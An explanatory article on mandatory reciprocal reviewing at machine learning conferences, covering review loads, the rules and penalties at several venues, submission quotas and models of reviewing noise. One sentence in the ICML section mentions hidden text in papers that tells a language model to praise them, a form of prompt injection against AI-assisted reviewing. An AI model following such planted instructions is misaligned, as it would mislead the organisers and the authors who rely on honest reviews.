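# Mandatory reciprocal reviewing at machine learning conferences and its effect on research quality

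## How machine learning conferences review papers, and why authors were asked to do it

Mandatory reciprocal reviewing is a rule that requires people who submit papers to a conference to review other people's submissions in return. The rule applies either to all of a paper's authors or to one of them, called the reciprocal reviewer. Several of the largest machine learning conferences have adopted such a rule, and some reject the papers of authors who review late, carelessly or not at all.

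Peer review is much older than reciprocal reviewing. Before a paper is published, a few other researchers in the field read it, write an assessment and advise the organisers to accept or reject it. They almost always do this voluntarily and unpaid, and Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that much of the work falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. Reciprocal reviewing makes reviewing a condition of submitting a paper. Organisers introduced it because submissions were growing faster than the number of people able to judge them. Whether it has helped or harmed research quality is harder to determine, partly because people mean different things by quality.

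### Why conferences matter so much in this field

Most sciences publish mainly in journals. Kim, Lee and Lee explain in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) that conferences became the first-tier outlets in machine learning because the field moves so fast. A conference paper can carry as much weight as an article in a prestigious journal. The best-known general venues are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

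NeurIPS (2026) is giving 88 papers from three journals a place at its December meeting, whereas the main track of the 2025 conference accepted 5,290 papers. The journals take papers on a rolling schedule, so an editor who cannot find the right reviewer this month can look again next month. A conference has a fixed date and venue, and its organisers need tens of thousands of reviews within the same few weeks. In 2025, some authors asked NeurIPS for a chance to answer objections that came up late in the process. The chairs replied in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* that offering this fairly to everyone would have added weeks and derailed the planning of the conference.

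The growth has also affected journals. In June 2026, the editors of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), the journal that supplied 64 of those 88 papers, introduced annual submission quotas for authors.

### One paper, from submission to decision

The ICLR 2027 call for papers set deadlines of 18 September 2026 for registering an abstract and 25 September for uploading the full text. Authors submitted both through OpenReview, the website that handles submissions and reviews for much of the field. The organisers can reject a paper at any point for breaking the rules, for instance by revealing who wrote it or running over the page limit. This is called desk rejection, and it does not depend on what reviewers think of the work. The organisers desk-rejected 779 papers in the previous year's round, according to the retrospective by ICLR (2026).

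Next the organisers assign reviewers. Reviewers read the abstracts and bid by marking the papers they would like to review, and software combines these bids with estimates of expertise. But a reviewer can bid for a friend's paper, and the NeurIPS organisers warn in their 2026 handbook that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years. For this reason, the NeurIPS chairs relied less on bids in 2025 and more on OpenReview's automatic matching. They suspect that this change introduced other errors into the reviews, but they judged it worthwhile.

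Three or four reviewers then read the paper separately, and each writes an assessment and gives a rating. The process is double-blind, meaning that reviewers do not see the authors' names and authors never learn who reviewed their paper. Some reviews do not arrive, so for 2026 NeurIPS scheduled a week in July, after the ordinary review period, for emergency reviews.

ICLR released its reviews on 5 November, and authors had until 18 November to reply with a rebuttal. Authors may use the rebuttal to add results or correct a misreading, and reviewers may change their ratings in response. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores only to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion that followed.

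The area chair matters most in that private discussion. An area chair oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, leads the reviewers' discussion and writes the meta-review, a summary with a recommendation. Senior area chairs supervise area chairs, and programme chairs run the whole conference and decide the remaining cases. NeurIPS 2025 had 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs for 21,575 papers, or about 13 papers per area chair. Area chairs do more than average the ratings. The programme chairs often followed area chairs who argued for a paper against its reviewers, and they rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair found a serious flaw that the reviewers had missed.

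The order of these steps varies by conference. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, area chairs at NeurIPS 2026 write a first meta-review before the authors respond. ICLR keeps the older order, and its reviewers and area chairs have until 16 December to decide.

Many papers never receive a decision. Authors withdrew 5,042 submissions from ICLR 2026, which is often sensible after poor reviews. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of all submissions and 39% of those that received a decision.

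### Three meanings of "research quality"

Changing who reviews for a conference might change the reviews, the acceptance decisions or the resulting literature. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

*Review quality* is how useful, specific and well grounded a written review is. In *Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process*, Sculley, Snoek and Wiltschko (2019) describe searching hundreds of past NeurIPS and ICLR reviews in mid-2018 for good examples to print in a guide for reviewers. They wanted reviews that dealt clearly and thoroughly with a paper's soundness, clarity, originality and significance. Such reviews were so hard to find that the guide used snippets instead, each showing one virtue.

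*Consistency* is the degree to which a second, independent set of reviewers would reach the same decision about a paper. Each paper normally gets only one set of reviewers, so organisers have to run special experiments to measure consistency.

A *sound published record* is one in which the accepted papers' claims are true and the evidence supports them. Papers that cite nonexistent work are a crude example of what makes a record unsound. The organisers of ICLR 2026 found many such submissions, a common result of careless writing with language models. At least three people checked each flagged paper, and the organisers desk-rejected every case they could confirm. A reviewer could write a thoughtful review of such a paper, and two committees could agree to accept it, without anyone looking up the references.

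In explaining their new policies, the chairs of ICLR 2027 distinguish between two things reviewers judge. Correctness is whether the main claims come with convincing evidence, and significance is whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. The chairs regard correctness as mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work, and significance as entirely subjective. Two committees that disagree about a paper may therefore simply have different tastes, so low consistency does not by itself show that false results are being accepted. Agreement between committees doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct either, since every reviewer may skip the same laborious check.

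The chairs also say that review is meant to direct researchers' attention to the findings that deserve it, improve the work, tell outsiders which research is credible, and help institutions award jobs and grants. Authors who want help with a draft depend on the quality of the reviews. A hiring committee that counts acceptances needs consistent decisions, and a policymaker who relies on a finding mostly needs it to be true.

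### More papers, and the load on each reviewer

Submissions have been growing quickly for years. Sculley and colleagues reported that, in the year before they wrote, submissions had risen by 47% at ICML, 50% at NeurIPS and almost 100% at ICLR. NeurIPS received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. ICLR received 11,603 in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026, the latest official count (ICLR, 2026). The 2027 round is far larger. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) counted 40,458 papers with public ratings by early November, against 18,791 on the same measure a year earlier.

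Kim and colleagues attribute the growth to worldwide interest in AI, funding that depends on frequent publication, and language models that make papers easier to write. The ICLR chairs agree that AI tools have made papers easier to produce but note that much of the growth came before those tools were good at research. Arbuzov and colleagues decline to say what caused the 2027 jump because their data don't test possible causes.

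What growth means for a reviewer is a matter of simple arithmetic:

review load = (papers × reviews per paper) ÷ reviewers

The clearest case is ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which handles papers on language technology in cycles through the year. Between the January and May cycles, submissions rose by 62% and the number of reviewers by 23%, according to figures in ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). At three reviews per paper, the load per reviewer rose from about 3.7 reviews (10,518 × 3 ÷ 8,633) to about 4.8 (17,087 × 3 ÷ 10,636). The number of qualified area chairs rose only from 1,415 to 1,424, so the load per chair rose from about seven papers to about 12. The table shows the same calculation for other venues, with the ICML figures taken from Dudík's *Use and Effects of LLMs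 in Peer Review* (2026).

| Venue | Papers | Reviewers | Load at three reviews per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Rolling Review, January 2026 | 10,518 | 8,633 | 3.7 |
| ACL Rolling Review, May 2026 | 17,087 | 10,636 | 4.8 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 1.9 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 2.7 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 3.2 |
| ICML 2026 | over 24,000 | 17,000 | about 4.2 |

These figures are lower bounds on how many reviews people wrote wherever a venue collected more than three per paper. The ICLR 2026 retrospective, for example, reports 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, about 3.9 per submission and 4.2 per reviewer. The fact sheet's larger figure of 21,674 reviewers may include people who signed up and wrote no reviews. The work is also divided unevenly. Volunteers at ACL Rolling Review can set a maximum load but authors on compulsory duty cannot, so the authors do the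 extra reviews.

Organisers can reduce the reviewing load only by limiting papers, collecting fewer reviews of each, or finding more reviewers. ICLR 2027 capped submissions per author, and its papers had received about 3.1 reviews each by early November. The editors of ACL Rolling Review already had the papers from the May surge, so they lowered the requirements for reviewers and gave more reviewing work to authors with several submissions. They conceded that this might harm review quality. They also refused requests for a lighter load, because they could not have found volunteers to take over the work.

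Recruiting more reviewers doesn't guarantee enough expertise. The NeurIPS chairs warn that at this scale papers are more likely to reach inexperienced reviewers and area chairs, and that even experienced reviewers struggle with topics too new to have an established community of experts. Verma reports that submissions to AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, roughly doubled for 2026, to nearly 29,000, while its programme committee tripled to 28,000. AAAI was able to find the people, but these figures don't measure how much the new members knew.

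### The commons argument

The case for making authors review treats reviewers' time as a shared resource, like a common pasture. Each herder gains by adding another animal and nobody gains by holding back, so together they ruin the pasture. A submission uses about three reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues use a working figure of three hours per review, and Sculley and colleagues use four, so each submission takes nine to twelve hours of other people's expert time. Authors pay nothing for this, and those who never review use other people's time without contributing their own.

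AAAI received 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors. Even if every member of its programme committee had also submitted a paper, more than three in five authors would not have served on the committee.

Sculley and colleagues made the argument early on in machine learning, and acknowledged in a note added after publication that ecologists had made it before them. *Pubcreds*, an essay from ecology, is blunter. It calls people who submit papers without doing a proportionate share of reviewing "cheats" and argues that they increasingly dominate the system.

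Sculley and colleagues were at least as worried about poor reviews as about missing ones, and they wanted area chairs to grade each review against a checklist and conferences to pay about $1,000 for each good one. They did not propose compulsory reviewing, though they came close to reciprocity in suggesting that authors who would struggle to pay a submission fee could review papers instead. They also thought conferences wasted much of their reviewers' time. In 2018, 1,366 NeurIPS submissions had average scores of 4 or below and were almost certain to be rejected, yet they took more than 4,000 reviews, the full capacity of nearly 700 reviewers. Quick triage would have freed many of those hours without making reviewing compulsory.

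*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for why conferences can't rely on goodwill. In a small community, people see who does their share, and those who don't lose their reputation. A conference with tens of thousands of anonymous reviewers no longer has that check. The paper proposes splitting the largest conferences into community-sized tracks where cooperation can work again, but most organisers have instead required authors to review.

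The conferences' own pages are unclear about when mandatory reciprocal reviewing began. The ICLR 2027 author guidelines describe the requirement as "following previous conferences" without identifying the first. By 2025, according to Kim and colleagues, several conferences required authors to review a certain number of papers as part of submitting.

The commons argument leaves out authors who are not suitable reviewers. According to the ICLR chairs, about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the list of reviewers. Some of those authors were doubtless avoiding the work, but many were newcomers whom the organisers would not have wanted as reviewers. A quarter of these papers were desk-rejected, and those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Still, the chairs call many of them excellent. If a fifth of papers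 bring no reviewer, the rest must supply an average of 3.75 reviews each for every paper to get three.

Under the 2027 rule, even qualified authors can supply fewer reviews than their papers use. A paper with a qualified author must have one who is registered to review at least three papers, which matches the three reviews the paper uses. But anyone on three or more papers must write six reviews in total, so a researcher with five submissions whose co-authors do no reviewing can meet the requirement with six reviews, while the five papers use fifteen.

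## What the rules require of authors, and what they threaten

The amount of reviewing a mandate produces depends on who must review, how many reviews each person owes, and what happens to people who don't write them. Conferences have tried four designs. Some require one author of each paper to review, some add a further duty for people with several papers, and others call on every qualified author. Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has promised reviews only to papers whose authors provide a reviewer in return.

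### One reviewer per paper

In April 2024, ACL Rolling Review adopted the simplest version of the rule, a *reviewing workload requirement* that at least one author of each submission volunteer as a reviewer. The volunteer needed to have published at least three papers at the association's conferences in the previous five years. Authors could claim an exception if they were newcomers or were already serving as area chairs.

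The rule enlarged the pool of reviewers, but some big labs submitted many papers and nominated the same senior author on all of them, so they received much more reviewing than they gave. The editors tried to fix this in February 2025. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle* (2025) required a volunteer named on several papers to write four reviews for each, up to 16, and allowed a lab to nominate an experienced colleague who was not an author. Three months later the editors dropped these fixes because, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025), the big labs were still a problem and the rules had become too complicated. People in a large lab may not know about all of its submissions, so they can't work out how much reviewing they owe together.

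In 2025, the NeurIPS submission form required every paper to name one of its authors as reciprocal reviewer. *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, by Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, set no qualification test or number of reviews for these reviewers. NeurIPS also invited anyone who believed they had the experience to apply to the wider reviewer pool. The chairs put most of their effort into the penalties, which covered every reviewer who had also submitted a paper.

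The milder penalty was to withhold reviews, an idea NeurIPS took from the data-mining conference KDD. Reviewers and their co-authors could not see the reviews of their own papers until the reviewers had finished all their assigned reviews. The block ended at least two days before the rebuttal period closed, so authors could lose at most the first five days, which would leave them only two days to read their reviews, run any new experiments and write a reply. The penalty doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of a review, so it is easy to apply at a conference with 20,000 reviewers, but it also means a hasty review restores access as quickly as a careful one.

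NeurIPS could desk-reject a reviewer's own papers for a bad review. Area chairs and senior area chairs would flag poor reviews, such as placeholder text, even if they arrived on time. The reviewer then had a chance to fix the review. If serious problems remained and the programme chairs confirmed them, they could reject the papers at the meta-review stage.

In 2026 NeurIPS extended both penalties to area chairs who had submitted papers. If an area chair is late with the new early meta-reviews, they and their co-authors can't see the reviews or meta-reviews of their papers, up to the same two-day limit. Area chairs can receive this penalty even if they are late because their reviewers are late, so NeurIPS makes them responsible for warning their senior area chair about unresponsive reviewers. If an area chair writes demonstrably poor meta-reviews or ignores the reviewers despite offers of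 help, the Scientific Integrity Chair and Ethics Board review the case. The programme chairs may then reject the area chair's papers or ban them from future conferences.

### An extra duty for authors with several papers

ICLR and ICML kept the rule that each paper must supply one reviewer and began requiring prolific authors to review personally, so a lab can't leave all its reviewing to one person.

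ICLR says its reviewing mandate began with the 2025 conference. In 2026, every paper with a qualified author needed an author registered to review at least three papers. One accepted paper at ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML, or in an equivalent journal, was enough to qualify. Anyone with three or more submissions had to review at least six papers, unless they were an area chair or other organiser. The organisers would desk-reject a paper if it had a qualified author but nobody registered. They could also reject the papers of anyone with three or more submissions who had not finished reviewing by the rebuttal stage.

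ICLR's organisers added only some of the nominated authors to the reviewer pool, using criteria they did not list, and assured the others that their papers were safe. So some nominations produced no reviews, even though the conference was short of reviewers.

In 2026, ICML set the threshold for its personal duty to review at four papers, and its chairs could lower it to three if they ran short of reviewers. An author could be the reciprocal reviewer for at most two of their papers, which stopped labs from nominating one person for every submission. A paper was exempt, and ICML still reviewed it, if none of its authors were qualified to review, if all its qualified authors had reached that limit, or if they were already serving as area chairs or organisers.

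ICML's qualifications for reviewers were stricter than ICLR's. It required research experience equivalent to a second-year graduate student's and primary authorship of at least two peer-reviewed papers in related venues. ICML let reviewers decide what "primary author" meant, and did not penalise authors who nominated an unqualified colleague in good faith. Each reviewer would receive about five or six papers, and nobody could ask for fewer.

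ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* counts missed deadlines, slow communication and low-quality reviews as neglect. Breaking the conference's rules on language models also counts as neglect. ICML's *LLM Policy* set out two versions of these rules. The organisers may desk-reject every paper the negligent reviewer co-wrote, whatever its merit, even if that person was a volunteer rather than a reciprocal reviewer.

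Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that the chairs may reject every paper by any author of an offending paper. The offences include collusion, low-quality AI-generated submissions, and hidden text that tells a language model to praise the paper. Suppose a student hides such text in a paper co-written with a group leader who has nine other papers at the conference. The chairs may reject those nine too, even if the leader knew nothing about the text and the other co-authors have never met the student. Agarwal and colleagues say this is deliberate, because they want group leaders to be vigilant about what goes out under their names.

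ICML keeps the names of people it finds to have broken its ethics standards, and may share them with other conferences and journals that ask. It also promised free registration to the top quarter of its reviewers.

### Every qualified author

CVPR (the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition) had about 9,000 reviewers and more than 30,000 authors in 2024. For 2025, it required all authors to review, rather than nominees, unless they were already serving the conference in another role. The programme chairs assigned papers only to authors they considered qualified, and based the number of papers on each author's seniority and contribution to that year's submissions. Authors from outside computer vision were exempt, and the chairs made exceptions for parental leave and military service. ICCV (the International Conference on Computer Vision) adopted much the same rule that year,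 also without nominees, and exempted anyone new to the field.

Both conferences threatened to reject the papers of "highly irresponsible" reviewers. Their examples were one-sentence reviews, reviews written by a language model, and reviews that were irrelevant or missed a large part of the paper. Honest misunderstandings and unpopular opinions did not count. An area chair flagged the review and the programme chairs made the decision. According to ACL Rolling Review, CVPR carried out the threat and rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted.

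ICCV treated lateness just as severely. Its organisers wrote that reviewers had come to expect an unofficial grace period, and that some ignored repeated reminders and never submitted anything. From 2025, a reviewer who missed the deadline risked having every paper they had co-written rejected, and the organisers warned co-authors so that they could put pressure on the reviewer. CVPR adopted this rule for 2026 and widened its definition of an irresponsible review to include comments that could apply to any paper and factual errors that showed superficial reading. The rejections come before authors receive their reviews, so a co-author can lose a paper without learning what the reviewers thought of it.

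For 2026, the programme chairs of the vision conference CVPR also planned to give the chairs of related future conferences each reviewer's OpenReview ID and statistics on the quality and timeliness of their reviews. CVPR and ICCV, another vision conference, had announced similar plans in 2025. Sharing these records could restore, at least among organisers, some of the influence of reputation that anonymous reviewing at this scale has removed. The penalty is vague, since CVPR does not specify how long other venues may keep the records or how they may use them.

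ACL Rolling Review copied CVPR's approach in May 2025. Any qualified author could now receive papers to review, and labs could no longer nominate outsiders. To qualify, an author needed two papers at the association's main venues and one more there or at a major machine learning venue. The editors had simulated the rule on their February cycle and expected an average of about four reviews per reviewer. Qualified authors could ask for an exemption, such as for parental leave, and experienced reviewers could still supervise a junior colleague who wrote the review. Anyone the chairs judged highly irresponsible could not submit to the next cycle or send already reviewed papers to the next conference, so their co-authors had to wait too.

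By January 2026, the editors were automatically rejecting papers whose authors had not registered in time and withholding reviews from late reviewers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Incentives 2026*. These penalties could not turn unqualified authors into reviewers. In the May 2026 cycle, 38% of papers came from authors with no available publication record, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). At three reviews each, those roughly 6,500 papers would need about 19,500 reviews, or 1.8 of the 4.8 that the average reviewer had to write.

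The editors had described the May surge as a "luxury problem" of too many good-faith papers. ACL Rolling Review let authors who objected to their reviewing load withdraw their papers without the usual penalty, and said the association was considering limits on submissions for the first time.

### Review capacity as the price of a review

Until October 2026, the association accepted papers for review and then looked for enough reviewers. Since then, it has reviewed only as many papers as its reviewers can handle.

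ACL Rolling Review guarantees a paper a review only if its authors name a qualified "service contributor", someone who will serve as a reviewer, area chair or senior area chair. Each person can cover at most two papers, which means at most ten reviews or 16 meta-reviews. If authors name someone on more than two, a random draw decides which papers that person covers. The remaining papers and those with no contributor enter a lottery for spare reviewing capacity, and the editors desk-reject the papers that lose. Resubmitted revisions also need a contributor.

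The contributor need not be an author but must know the paper and vouch that it is ready for consideration at a top conference. The association's ethics committee may punish people who systematically endorse spam. Contributors must register within 48 hours of the submission deadline, and the editors grant no exemptions after that. In an emergency, contributors must find a willing and qualified substitute, or the editors will reject every paper the contributors cover or co-wrote. Contributors must finish their reviews even if the editors reject their paper during the process, for instance for a formatting violation.

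A highly irresponsible contributor loses their own papers and the papers they cover. They may also temporarily lose their standing as a contributor, and would then need someone else to cover their papers or have to enter the lottery.

ACL Rolling Review also limits each author to 20 papers per cycle, with no more than five as first or joint first author. The editors considered letting newcomers submit one paper without offering any reviewing. They rejected the idea because most authors whose papers supplied no reviewer in the May cycle had submitted only one, so the exemption would have left most of the reviewing load from such papers in place.

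Instead, the association broadened its criteria for qualified reviewers in August 2026, and proposed mentors for newcomers and a way for experienced junior reviewers to earn qualified status. People with excellent reviewing records but too few papers can apply for manual verification. The editors built the lottery in October, in time for papers aimed at the NAACL and COLING conferences, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Changelog*. The association's main conference will follow, with a deadline of 4 January 2027 for submitting through the same system, according to ACL's *Main Conference Papers*.

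The table compares the mandates. Where a rule exempts papers with no qualified author, those papers still receive reviews.

| Venue | Who must review | Test of qualification | Reviews owed | Exemptions | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | One named author per paper | None announced | None announced | None announced | Reviews withheld from late reviewers and their co-authors; desk rejection for gross neglect |
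| ICLR 2026 | One author per paper; everyone with 3 or more papers | One paper at ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML or an equivalent journal | 3 or more; 6 or more for the prolific | Papers with no qualified author; organisers and area chairs | Desk rejection |
| ICML 2026 | One author per paper; everyone with 4 or more papers | Primary author of two papers in related venues | About 5 or 6 | Papers with no qualified author, or with all of them at the two-paper limit; organisers and area chairs | Desk rejection of all the reviewer's papers |
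| CVPR 2025 | All authors, though only qualified ones receive papers | Chairs' judgment | Varies with seniority and contribution | Other roles; authors from other fields; parental leave; military service | Desk rejection; records shared with later venues |
| ICCV 2025 | All qualified authors | Not new to or outside computer vision | None announced | Other roles | Desk rejection of all the reviewer's papers, including for lateness; records shared |
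| ACL Rolling Review, May 2025 | All qualified authors | Two papers at main ACL venues and one more | About 4 on average, by simulation | Other roles; case by case | Exclusion from the next cycle |
| ACL Rolling Review, October 2026 | One contributor per paper, author or not | Wider criteria, or manual verification | Up to 10 for two papers | None; papers without a contributor enter a lottery | Desk rejection of every paper the contributor covers or co-wrote |

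### ICLR's quotas and gift authorship

ICLR kept the same reviewing duties for 2027 and began limiting submissions. Nobody may appear on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper that has no qualified author. Researchers who have never published at a listed venue can therefore submit only one paper without a qualified co-author. The list of qualifying venues has grown from three conferences and equivalent journals to 25 conferences and journals, including those in vision, language and robotics. The longer list creates more potential reviewers and leaves fewer people subject to the one-paper limit.

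If authors are still over a limit at the deadline, ICLR's organisers desk-reject papers at random until everyone is within it. The vision conferences limited authors to 25 papers in 2025 and rejected the excess papers that were registered last, so authors could choose which to protect. Under ICLR's random selection, a group could lose its best paper.

The chairs based the one-paper limit on the poor record of ICLR 2026 papers with no reviewer among their authors. These made up 20% of papers, and the organisers desk-rejected a quarter of them. According to ICLR, about 15% of these papers had a single author, and about 40% had authors with more than one such paper.

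These numbers are good evidence of a burden, but weaker evidence that unqualified authors caused it. The chairs compared author lists with the final list of reviewers. Since ICLR 2026 had turned away some nominated authors, the 20% probably includes papers whose authors were qualified and willing. ICLR could also desk-reject a paper for failing to register a reviewer, so some of the rejected papers may have broken only the reciprocity rule. A quarter of 20% of 19,525 papers is about 980, but ICLR reported 779 desk rejections for the whole conference. Rounding could explain the difference, or the chairs may have counted differently.

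These figures suggest that the one-paper limit would have removed less than 8% of all papers in the 2026 round. Only the 40% with repeat submitters would have been over the limit, and some of those papers would still have been allowed. The effect may have been larger in 2027, when the chairs expected many more papers without reviewers. But the 2027 round had more than twice as many papers as the one before, even with both quotas in force.

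Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the 20-paper limit in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs doubt that anyone can contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, and concede that they could have defended a much lower limit. They didn't set one because junior researchers can't always control which papers their group leader expects to co-author, and might have lost their submissions if a stricter limit had been introduced at short notice.

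The chairs acknowledge that the quotas will hurt some good researchers. An established scientist from another field may not have published at any venue on the list. A junior researcher may have several good papers waiting because earlier conferences reviewed them badly. The chairs judged this harm smaller than the burden on everyone else.

They also concede that the quota encourages gift authorship, or listing someone as an author who did not contribute to the work. An unqualified group with four papers can submit only one, but if it adds a qualified researcher to each paper, it can submit all four. The reviewing duty does little to limit this because it is capped at six reviews, so a researcher who agrees to be listed could in principle make 20 papers eligible by doing six reviews. The 20-paper limit is partly meant to contain this practice, and the chairs ask people to report any cases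 they find.

ICML's rules give authors less reason to add a false author, because they exempt papers with no qualified author. ACL Rolling Review has made this unnecessary by allowing outsiders to serve as contributors. A qualified outsider could still vouch for a paper they barely know, but only for two papers per cycle, and they would have to review papers in return.

### Five papers, two qualified authors

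To see the differences, suppose a research group submits five papers. Its leader and a postdoctoral researcher co-author all five. They are qualified to review, and neither is an area chair. The other authors are students who have never published, and each appears on one paper.

At ICML 2026, the leader is the reciprocal reviewer for two papers and the postdoc is the reciprocal reviewer for two more. The fifth paper is exempt because both have reached their limit of two. Both would have to review in any case, because each has more than four submissions. If each reviews five or six papers, they write 10 to 12 reviews between them. ICML told area chairs to make sure each paper had four reviewers and received at least three good reviews, so the group's five papers use 15 to 20 reviews.

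At ICLR 2027, both authors have at least three papers, so each owes six reviews. Together they write 12 reviews, and their five papers receive about 15. The quotas don't affect them.

Under the new rule at ACL Rolling Review, the leader and the postdoc can cover four papers. Between them, they may have to write up to 20 reviews. The *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* call for exactly three reviewers per paper, so those four papers use 12. The surplus allows the system to review some papers from the lottery. The group must find an outside contributor for its fifth paper or enter it in the lottery.

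| | Reviews the two must write | Reviews the group's papers use | The fifth paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 10 to 12 | 15 to 20 | Exempt, and still reviewed |
| ICLR 2027 | At least 12 | About 15 | Reviewed |
| ACL Rolling Review, October 2026 | Up to 20 | 12, or 15 with the fifth paper | Outside contributor or lottery |

So only the ACL Rolling Review rule can make this group give as much reviewing as it receives. ICML has the same limit of two papers per reviewer, but it exempts a group that runs out of reviewers, while ACL Rolling Review enters the group in a lottery.

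At ICLR, the total also depends on how authorship is divided. If the leader were on three of the papers and the postdoc on the other two, ICLR would require six reviews from the leader and three from the postdoc, or nine in total. ICML would still require 10 to 12, and ACL's requirement would not change.

Dividing the papers would also reduce the group's risk. If the postdoc is an author of all five and neglects the reviewing, ICLR and ICML may reject all five, including the two that the leader was covering. ACL Rolling Review will reject them all unless the postdoc finds a substitute. If the papers were divided, the same neglect would put only the postdoc's two at risk.

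## What theory predicts when authors must review

A reviewing mandate gives a conference more reviews, or spreads the same reviews over more people. Whether decisions improve depends on how badly overload affects reviewers' judgment, how authors respond to worse judgment, and how hard people work when they review under threat of a penalty. Mathematical models of these effects are based on little data, so they are more useful for showing which quantities matter than for forecasting.

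### Noise that grows with the load

Tang, Handfield and Garcia model overload in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*. A conference receives papers whose true quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1. It sees only a score for each paper, which is the quality plus a random error, and it accepts the tenth of papers with the highest scores. The noise is the typical size of the error on this 0-to-1 scale. The main assumption is that noise falls when fewer papers reach the reviewers:

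effective noise = baseline noise × (share of papers reviewed)^β

The exponent β sets how strongly noise responds to load. If the conference reviews only 90% of its papers, noise falls by 10% when β is 1 and by 57% when β is 8.

Tang and colleagues then consider a voluntary lottery in which the conference rejects, say, one in ten of the entered papers at random before review, but accepts as many papers overall as before. The lottery loses some good papers in exchange for more accurate judgments of the rest. If reviewers made no errors, a lottery covering every paper would lower the average quality of accepted papers from 0.95 to about 0.944, because the conference would have to go further down its list to fill its places. The lottery raises average quality only if reviews are noisy enough and the noise falls enough when reviewers have fewer papers.

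The lottery works best when it includes every paper below some quality cutoff and exempts the rest. Removing any paper reduces the reviewing load by the same amount, but removing one that reviewers would almost certainly have rejected does almost no harm, while removing an excellent one does a lot.

Authors in the model care about publishing their own paper, the average quality of what the conference publishes, and the penalty for being rejected. Those with weak papers lose little by entering, so they enter. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, there is again a cutoff, but it is lower than the best one. The lottery achieves almost none of its potential gain when authors weight their private benefit nine times as heavily as the quality of the literature, and more than 80% when the weights are reversed.

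The gain also roughly halves when the number of authors rises from 100 to 500, because each person's choice has less effect on the total load. Goodwill would achieve even less at a conference with 20,000 papers, which supports the case for compulsion. ACL Rolling Review's compulsory lottery differs from this one because it draws from papers without a contributor, regardless of what their authors think of them.

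The model's best-known result is that doubling the noise lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%. At a β of 8, the ideal lottery more than offsets this loss.

### How much does load matter?

Tang and colleagues call their β of 8 illustrative, and their data suggest a far lower value. They measured how much reviewers disagreed about the same paper at ICLR each year from 2017 to 2025, and compared this with the number of submissions. Leaving out 2020, when disagreement was unusually high, they estimate β at about 0.06. At that value, reviewing 10% fewer papers would reduce noise by less than 1%.

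At ICLR's estimated noise, a lottery for all papers would need a β of about 1 to improve the programme, even if the conference accepted only 10% of papers. At acceptance rates of 20% or 32%, β would have to exceed 20. ICLR accepts about 27%, so in this model a full lottery would make its programme worse even with a β of 8.

The 22% loss also depends on the starting noise level. It corresponds to noise rising from 0.3 to 0.6, but the estimate for ICLR is about 0.065. Doubling that figure in the same model lowers the average quality of accepted papers from about 0.93 to 0.89, a loss of roughly 5%. The true loss is probably larger, since real ratings bunch in the middle of the scale, where a small error can change a paper's rank considerably.

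The estimate of β comes from eight points at one conference and is probably too low. The number of reviews per paper rose from 3.0 to 4.1, and averaging more reviews hides some of the growing disagreement. This explains only a little of the gap, because disagreement between individual reviewers rose by 38% while submissions grew more than twentyfold, which still implies a β of only about 0.1. The more serious problem is that submissions are a poor measure of load. ICLR recruited more reviewers as it grew, so each person's load may have risen much less than the number of papers. Arbuzov and colleagues have since analysed ratings from the 2027 round, but comparing years can't isolate the effect of giving the same reviewers more papers.

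The value of a mandate depends on β, which is unknown. If a mandate cuts each reviewer's load from four papers to three, noise falls under the formula by 25% when β is 1 and by less than 2% when β is 0.06.

### Noisy reviewing attracts weaker papers

Tang and colleagues hold the supply of papers fixed, whereas Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, let authors decide whether to submit. Each author has a rough sense of how good their paper is and submits if the expected reward exceeds the cost of submitting. If publication is worth five times that cost, authors submit whenever they think they have at least a one-in-five chance of acceptance.

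Accurate reviewing keeps weak papers away because their authors expect rejection. Noisier reviewing gives weak papers a better chance, so more people submit them. Editors must then give their best reviewers more work or recruit less accurate ones, which makes reviews noisier still and attracts more weak papers. The model settles at a new equilibrium with a heavier reviewing load. Because of this feedback, when the career rewards of publishing rise, submissions rise by more than they would if review accuracy held steady, and a one-off surge takes longer to fade. Readers aren't necessarily worse off, because reviewers also have more papers to choose from.

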